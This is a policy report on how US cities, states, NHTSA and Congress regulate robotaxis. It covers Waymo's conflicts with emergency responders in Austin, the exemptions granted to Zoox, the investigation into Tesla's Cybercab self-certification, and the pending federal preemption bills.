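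Waymo did not attend. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the company had told council members so beforehand, saying it had already answered officials' questions and given them a confidential account of the night. The city could not compel it to explain itself in public. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting* reported that council member Paige Ellis and four colleagues had written to Waymo that it was unacceptable for emergency workers to leave their vehicles to move a robotaxi.

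Korosec took up the same issue on March 27. Her colleague Sean O'Kane had found at least six cases in which first responders had to drive a stuck Waymo out of the way, and had concluded that the company relied on publicly funded services to do it. "For those who shrug, I would suggest they think about what's coming," Korosec wrote. Motional, Zoox and Tesla all had plans to expand, and each might depend on emergency crews to a different degree. Austin supports her argument about scale. The city's website lists six AV operators, and its police and firefighters have to know how to move each company's cars.

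The Texas legislature passed SB 2807 in its 2025 regular session, before the school district issued the first of those 25 tickets. The shooting therefore did not lead to the state's licensing rules, although they took effect less than three months after it. The law requires companies to give the Department of Public Safety a plan that tells responders how to reach support staff, tow the car and see whether it is driving itself. Texas DPS's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), dated two days before the shooting, lists 16 companies, including Waymo. The officer on Nueces Street knew how to move the car, but the city had no way to make the cars stay away or obey a hand signal, and the new law does not require a plan for that.

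Texas has since given the public an online form for reporting serious safety concerns, according to Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026), which also confirms that local police still enforce traffic law. Such concerns have arisen in Houston, where a Waymo car tried to enter a carpool lane the wrong way in March, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Austin still relies largely on cooperation. Its first responders trained on Tesla's Cybercab in September, Leh (2026) reported in *Austin first responders train to handle Tesla Cybercabs as severe weather approaches*.

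### New York, Massachusetts and Illinois

State law is the obstacle to robotaxis in New York, so the city has not needed to fight preemption. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed changing the traffic law to allow robotaxis in the rest of the state but not in New York City, the state's largest market. She withdrew the plan in February 2026, according to IT之家's *纽约叫停自动驾驶出租车扩张计划，Waymo 表示失望* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article. The city then let Waymo's testing permits lapse in March.

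*New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) puts the taxi lobby in its headline but also names the mayor and labor unions as opponents. Lobbying has not settled the matter so far, although Uber and Waymo spent more than $15 million on it in the state in the first half of 2026 (Jefferson, 2026, *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*). That total is a poor measure of lobbying on robotaxis, because $12.7 million of it came from an Uber-backed group campaigning to change insurance law. In September, a Waymo-backed group began a traffic safety campaign in Albany. Its roster includes Christine Quinn, a former speaker of the New York City Council, and a former state motor vehicle commissioner (Jefferson, 2026, *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*).

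In Massachusetts, the governor's office similarly dropped a provision to authorize AVs after unions opposed it. *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls* (Shepherd, 2026) reported that an Illinois bill for a pilot program had stalled by mid-November while Waymo's cars mapped Chicago. Rideshare drivers there fear for their jobs. In all three states, the companies needed new legislation and their opponents only had to block it, whereas in Texas the cities would need a new law.

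### Washington's permits, cap and mileage tax

Washington, D.C., does not allow AVs to operate without a driver. Because it has no state government above it, its council can propose terms that Austin's is not allowed to. Council member Charles Allen's 2026 bill would create permits for commercial service, limit the number of vehicles and tax each mile they travel. The city would split the revenue between a fund to support workers and the regional transit system, WMATA. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* describes the bill and a July 13 hearing on it, where Allen argued that a city that allows AVs later can learn from the places that already have them.

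The companies generally supported the bill, since it would open a market now closed to them, but worried that the cap and the tax would hold the business back. Uber and Lyft wanted explicit permission to put AVs on the same networks as human drivers, while Waymo and Tesla thought the bill did not need it. Some people with disabilities said a robotaxi would not refuse a passenger with a guide dog, as human drivers sometimes do. Others feared that without specific accessibility requirements, robotaxis would exclude the same people as existing services.

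### Uniform rules or local control

The companies argue against local rules on the grounds that a taxi service covers a metropolitan area, and a car that must change its behavior at each city limit costs more to run and takes longer to launch. Waymo warned California's regulators about such a patchwork of rules. Events in Texas support the claim about delay. In the week before the Austin shooting, Waymo deployed its cars in San Antonio, Dallas and Houston, and none of those cities had the power to delay the launches. The claim about cost is plausible but would be more persuasive with a figure.

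Delay may also lead to more deaths if the cars are safer than human drivers. Adie Tomer, who studies transportation at the Brookings Institution, told the Texas Tribune that the cars' fatality rate is already much lower than that of human drivers. Tray Gober, an Austin injury lawyer, disagreed and said the vehicles were not ready. Travis County had 15,872 crashes in 2024. Austin recorded only two involving self-driving cars, while federal data show somewhat more, but fewer than two dozen. These counts can't settle the disagreement because calculating a crash rate also requires the number of miles driven.

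A car can avoid every collision and still block an ambulance, so a low crash rate would not resolve the cities' complaint about emergency access. Fast launches make this problem worse. San Antonio's police and firefighters had met with Waymo before service began there, but Dallas was still working out its emergency procedures in March, after the cars had arrived. A state could address the problem with one rule for all companies, like California's two-minute evacuation order, without every city having its own permit.

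Rules on how robotaxis respond to fire engines would not help with jobs. Drivers in Chicago and New York object to the service itself, so a legislature can only refuse to allow it, limit it or compensate the drivers. Allen's bill in Washington would limit the service with a cap and compensate drivers through a tax. The companies have doubts about both the cap and the tax.

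## Federal exemptions and the bills Congress has not passed

The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), not state or city rules, determine whether a robotaxi needs a brake pedal. NHTSA does not approve cars before they go on sale. Instead, under U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, a manufacturer certifies that its own vehicle meets every applicable standard and fixes a permanent label to it, a process called self-certification. A company may not certify a vehicle if, using reasonable care, it has reason to know the certificate is false or misleading in a material respect. NHTSA can investigate afterward and order a recall.

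A company that modifies a production car can easily self-certify. Waymo has not needed a federal exemption because it adds sensors and software to cars that keep their steering wheels and pedals (Tolomia, 2026, *Amazon's Zoox wins federal clearance to deploy paid robotaxis without steering wheels*). No federal standard covers how well the software drives.

A vehicle designed without manual controls is harder to certify because the brake standard calls for a pedal, and other standards cover mirrors, windshield wipers and defrosting. A company can apply for an exemption, or it can argue that a rule about the driver's view does not apply to a vehicle with no driver. Tesla and Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, have both made that argument.

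### Two kinds of exemption

NHTSA can grant a demonstration exemption for purposes such as research. It can also grant a Part 555 exemption, named after the regulations that govern it, which allows commercial use.

| | Demonstration exemption | Part 555 exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies | The company running the demonstration | The manufacturer |
| What it must show | A permitted purpose, such as research or demonstration | That the exemption serves the public interest and meets one of four legal grounds |
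| Number of vehicles | No limit in the statute; NHTSA lists the vehicles it covers | Usually 2,500 in any 12-month period |
| Duration | No limit in the statute; one year for Zoox | Usually two years, renewable |
| Public comment | Not required by the statute | Required |
| Paid rides | Not allowed for Zoox | Allowed for Zoox |

The four grounds for a Part 555 exemption are economic hardship, the development of a new safety feature, the development of a low-emission vehicle, and overall safety at least equal to that of a compliant vehicle. The U.S. Code sets different limits for hardship exemptions, which can last three years but are open only to manufacturers that make no more than 10,000 vehicles a year. Zoox used the overall safety ground, which requires a detailed analysis of the whole vehicle.

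NHTSA originally used demonstration exemptions only for imported vehicles, and it exempted 347 imported autonomous vehicles from 2016 through 2024 (NHTSA, 2025). It opened the program to vehicles built in the United States in April 2025, and that August it announced that Zoox was the first company to benefit.

Established carmakers can also test noncompliant vehicles without an exemption if they sold certified vehicles in the United States before December 2015 and agree not to sell the test vehicles. Tesla meets the date requirement and Zoox does not, but the provision covers only testing and evaluation.

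### Zoox certifies its own vehicle

On June 30, 2022, Zoox certified that a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals, able to drive in either direction, met all applicable standards. NHTSA demanded an explanation in September and, after reading the answer, opened an investigation on March 3, 2023. NHTSA (2023) wanted to know how much Zoox had relied on its own test procedures or on its own judgment that certain standards did not apply.

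Investigators inspected two vehicles and reported "multiple apparent noncompliances" in December 2024. In its closing document, NHTSA (2025) called Zoox "an outlier in the industry" for certifying the vehicles instead of seeking an exemption.

In its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), Zoox maintained that it had certified the vehicles in good faith under a reasonable reading of the standards. It noted that NHTSA had previously accepted that a driver's seat and some manual controls were not required, and suggested that the agency could resolve the ambiguity by issuing an interpretation. But Zoox understood that NHTSA would accept only an exemption, so it applied for one "to resolve this matter."

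NHTSA granted the exemption on August 4, 2025, and closed the investigation. It required Zoox to remove or cover every statement that the vehicles met federal standards. Korosec (2025), in *Federal regulators give Zoox an exemption for its custom-built robotaxis*, reported both decisions two days later and said they cleared up "a long-standing debate" over compliance. The decisions ended the dispute between Zoox and NHTSA without settling who had been right, because the exemption made a ruling unnecessary. That left Tesla able to make much the same argument a year later.

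Korosec also noted that the federal investigation into Zoox's certification had not slowed the company down. Zoox began testing the vehicles on public roads in early 2023, later expanded to Las Vegas and San Francisco, and kept them on the road for more than two years while under investigation.

Korosec was less precise about the legal framework. She wrote that Zoox's exemption was connected to AV STEP, which she said allowed NHTSA to approve commercial sales. AV STEP was a rule NHTSA had proposed in January 2025, but the agency granted the exemption through the Automated Vehicle Exemption Program, under its existing power over demonstrations. She used the correct name in her September article on Zoox's next application.

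The demonstration exemption came with 28 conditions. Zoox could not keep fares, and at first it could run no more than 50 vehicles at a time. It had to stay on approved routes and off the road in heavy rain or winds above 25 miles an hour. It also had to report any vehicle that stopped in a traffic lane for more than two minutes and could not move without help. Most of these conditions restrict how the vehicles operate, which federal regulators normally leave to the states. NHTSA could impose them on Zoox because Zoox needed an exemption, but it cannot do the same with Waymo, whose cars have steering wheels and so don't need one.

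### The exemption for paid rides

Zoox applied for a Part 555 exemption on August 22, 2025. Korosec (2025) confirmed the application with the company a month later in *Zoox asks federal regulators for exemption to launch a commercial robotaxi service*, crediting Bloomberg with the original report. She explained that the exemption Zoox already had from August covered only research and demonstrations, so the company could not start charging for the free service it had just opened to the public in Las Vegas.

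Zoox's application covered parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, rear visibility, lights, windows and crash protection. NHTSA asked for public comment in March 2026. TTD, a federation of transportation unions, wanted NHTSA to make Zoox keep operational control of its vehicles. It also wanted NHTSA to approve in advance any change in where and when the vehicles could drive, and to require reports on malfunctions and remote human interventions.

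NHTSA announced on July 30, 2026, that it had approved Zoox's Part 555 exemption. The exemption runs from July 31, 2026, to July 31, 2028 (Federal Register, 2026). Nuro had received one in 2020 for its delivery vehicle, but Zoox's was the first for a purpose-built robotaxi. General Motors had sought one for Cruise's Origin shuttle but never received it, according to InsideEVs.

Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, or 5,000 in total, though news reports differ on the number. The company had asked for "not more than 2,500 exempted vehicles for each 12-month period" (Federal Register, *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements*, 2026), and NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced approval for "up to 2,500 vehicles annually for two years." NHTSA's administrator,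 Jonathan Morrison, gave Reuters the same figure in an interview carried by Carrier Management (2026). The Eno Center for Transportation describes an exemption "to operate 2,500 vehicles for two years," which sounds like a total. Transport Topics' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* has the larger number in its headline and 2,500 a year in its summary.

The limit hardly mattered yet because Zoox had only 105 vehicles. Permission to charge for rides in them mattered more. On the same day, NHTSA announced a rule that lets the agency extend exemptions to vehicles built before the exemptions took effect.

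The exemption does not replace state permits. Zoox planned to start charging for rides in Las Vegas in August, but in California it still needed a deployment permit from the DMV and then the CPUC's Driverless Deployment permit.

NHTSA concluded that the vehicle was at least as safe as one that met the waived standards. But it assessed the vehicle's braking, visibility and crash protection more than how well its software drives. The agency acknowledged, in a passage quoted in Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too*, that no performance requirements exist for an automated system that replaces the driver. It added that it had "no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" when deciding on an exemption.

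In June, a Zoox robotaxi drove into an active fire scene in Las Vegas because it could not detect heavy smoke, and the company recalled the software on its whole fleet. None of the eight standards concerns smoke, but NHTSA tried to cover such risks through the terms of the exemption. Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops, and NHTSA will issue "Operational Authorizations" that it can expand as the software improves. Zoox also may not sell the vehicles to the public, which provides some of the control that the unions wanted.

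### Tesla's Cybercab

Tesla did not apply for an exemption. On September 3, 2026, it began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, two-seat robotaxis without a fixed steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. It told NHTSA that it had certified that the vehicles met federal safety standards. NHTSA opened an investigation the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the investigation covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and examines how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards did not apply. NHTSA asked Zoox the same question in 2023.

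According to DaSilva (2026), in *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe*, Tesla's position is that the federal rules on manual controls do not cover the Cybercab. One sensible argument for this is that a mirror exists to show a driver what is behind the car, and the Cybercab has no driver. Axios reports that Tesla has long bet that it would not need permission because the Trump administration is getting rid of the rules that stand in its way.

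NHTSA responds that it has not finished changing the rules, and existing standards stay in force until the new ones are complete. Morrison said the agency supports automated vehicles but must ensure companies follow the law, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026).

Rob Grant, a former Cruise executive, told Axios that the Zoox decision helps Tesla because NHTSA has now said on the record that the driving software is not central to meeting the standards. He is right about Tesla's software, which has been criticized for relying on cameras alone. But NHTSA is investigating the Cybercab's equipment, and on that question the Zoox case hurts Tesla. *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026) contrasts Tesla with Zoox, which asked for permission and got it. Zoox had also tried self-certification first, and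 NHTSA's inspectors rejected its reading of the standards. Tesla could have read those findings before it certified the Cybercab.

Still, the Zoox precedent is administrative. NHTSA never made a final ruling on Zoox's interpretation, and no court has tested it. Tesla also had a commercial reason to avoid Part 555, because an exemption would have limited it to 2,500 vehicles a year. Tesla hoped to begin delivering Cybercabs to customers by the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026), but Zoox's exemption bars sales to the public.

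The case also shows a weakness in the Texas rules. The state relies on a company's own certification that its cars meet federal standards, and NHTSA is questioning that certification.

NHTSA sent Tesla 21 questions and required sworn answers by October 30. Scott (2026) reported that the agency asked whether a human could operate the Cybercab. Tesla answered, but the public version of its response contains no information, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026). Zoox had also kept parts of its application confidential, but it published its general argument.

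NHTSA opened a separate review, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), on October 9 to consider a petition alleging that Tesla's Cybercabs and Model Y robotaxis were speeding. The petitioner supplied three links to video footage. NHTSA had not yet decided whether to open a full investigation, and the outcome would not determine whether the Cybercab needs a brake pedal.

### Changing the standards

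NHTSA is rewriting the rules that make exemptions necessary. By July 2026 it had proposed changes to the standards on transmission shifting, windshield defrosting and wiping, tire information labels and brakes. It planned others on controls, lighting, mirrors, stability control and sun visors. NHTSA says that once these changes are finished, "individual vehicle exemptions may no longer be necessary."

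The federal requirement for foot-operated brakes, the basis for one of the most obvious objections to Tesla's Cybercab, still applied when Tesla launched. NHTSA's July list described the brake change as proposed, and the agency exempted Zoox from parts of the brake standard that same week. Xinhua's September report also lists brake pedals among the unfinished rules. The Eno Center for Transportation, however, wrote that a June update had removed the requirement for AVs.

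The new rules could eventually make Tesla's case moot, much as the exemption did for Zoox. But they would not automatically make cars built earlier compliant, because a vehicle must meet the standards in force when it was made.

Removing the pedal requirement would still leave the software without a federal standard. NHTSA is putting $5 million into a three-year consortium with an affiliate of the engineering body SAE to gather data for the first performance standards for AVs. The agency hopes for "a single national standard" that would end the patchwork of state rules. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety replied that the consortium should not replace binding rules made through the usual federal process.

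Federal law already stops states from setting a different standard for any aspect of vehicle performance that a federal standard covers. A binding federal rule on automated driving could therefore override some state requirements, which a consortium's recommendations cannot do. Even a binding rule might leave states free to decide where the cars operate and whether they may charge fares, so the companies need Congress to pass a law if they want to be certain of overriding those decisions.

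### Nine years of bills

Since 2017, members of Congress have repeatedly tried to let companies deploy more exempt vehicles and to limit what states can regulate through federal preemption of state rules.

| Proposal | Exempt vehicles per manufacturer each year | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Current law | 2,500 | In force |
| SELF DRIVE Act of 2017 | 25,000, rising to 100,000 | Passed the House |
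| AV START Act, 2017 | 15,000, rising to 80,000 | Approved by a Senate committee |
| Senate amendment, 2021 | 15,000, rising to 80,000 | Not enacted |
| SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 | 90,000 | Approved by a House subcommittee, 12–11 |

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2017 passed the House by voice vote that September. It would have barred states from regulating the design, construction and performance of AVs but left them registration, insurance and traffic law. The Senate's version, the AV START Act, cleared the Commerce Committee a month later, but several Democratic senators resisted bringing it to the floor. They objected that it displaced state rules before federal safety standards existed, and that companies could force injured passengers into private arbitration. Its sponsors tried and failed to attach it to other legislation in late 2018, and it expired when that Congress ended.

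Two of those sponsors, the Republican John Thune and the Democrat Gary Peters, tried again in 2021 with an amendment to a bill on technology research. They used the same numbers as the AV START Act and met much the same opposition, particularly from trial lawyers and the Teamsters union. The disagreement was more about who would be liable for crashes and what would happen to drivers' jobs than about the exact number of vehicles.

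The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case, as California already does. The Eno Center for Transportation says the bill would override state and local rules that prohibit AV passenger service, which would threaten the bans in New York and Washington, D.C. Its effect on California is less clear. The state issues permits for the service rather than prohibiting it, but a company denied a permit might argue that the denial amounts to a prohibition.

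Supporters of the bills want a national market and argue that 2,500 vehicles a year are too few to justify a production line for a new design. The argument about volume is stronger for Zoox than for Waymo, whose production cars don't count against any limit. It will also weaken if NHTSA finishes rewriting its standards, since companies would then need fewer exemptions and preemption would be the main thing left for Congress to provide.

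Opponents think the government is moving too fast. Cathy Chase, who leads Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, told Axios that there is "no evidence yet that they're safe." Her claim is too sweeping for Waymo, which has a long driving record, but that record does not show that other companies' software is safe. The objection to preemption is harder to answer, because Congress would take away a state's power to refuse a service while no federal agency had a standard for judging how well the cars drive. A safety case would fill part of that gap, but the manufacturer writes it, so its value would depend largely on whether NHTSA could reject a poor one.

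The 12–11 vote gave the bill little momentum. In the spring, a House committee left it out of the surface transportation bill, a large package of highway and transit programs. The package does cover autonomous trucks, and would let federal regulators override state trucking laws stricter than federal rules. The Eno Center for Transportation thought separate action on passenger vehicles was unlikely this session. Members facing midterm elections had little to gain from a divisive vote, and neither party had settled its position on jobs or preemption.

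A narrower bill deals with the problem that firefighters in San Francisco and Austin raised. In late July, Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, proposed the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act. Under his bill, NHTSA would have to write baseline safety rules for how AVs behave around first responders. Morrison had already warned companies about a pattern of driverless vehicles getting in the way of emergency crews. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.
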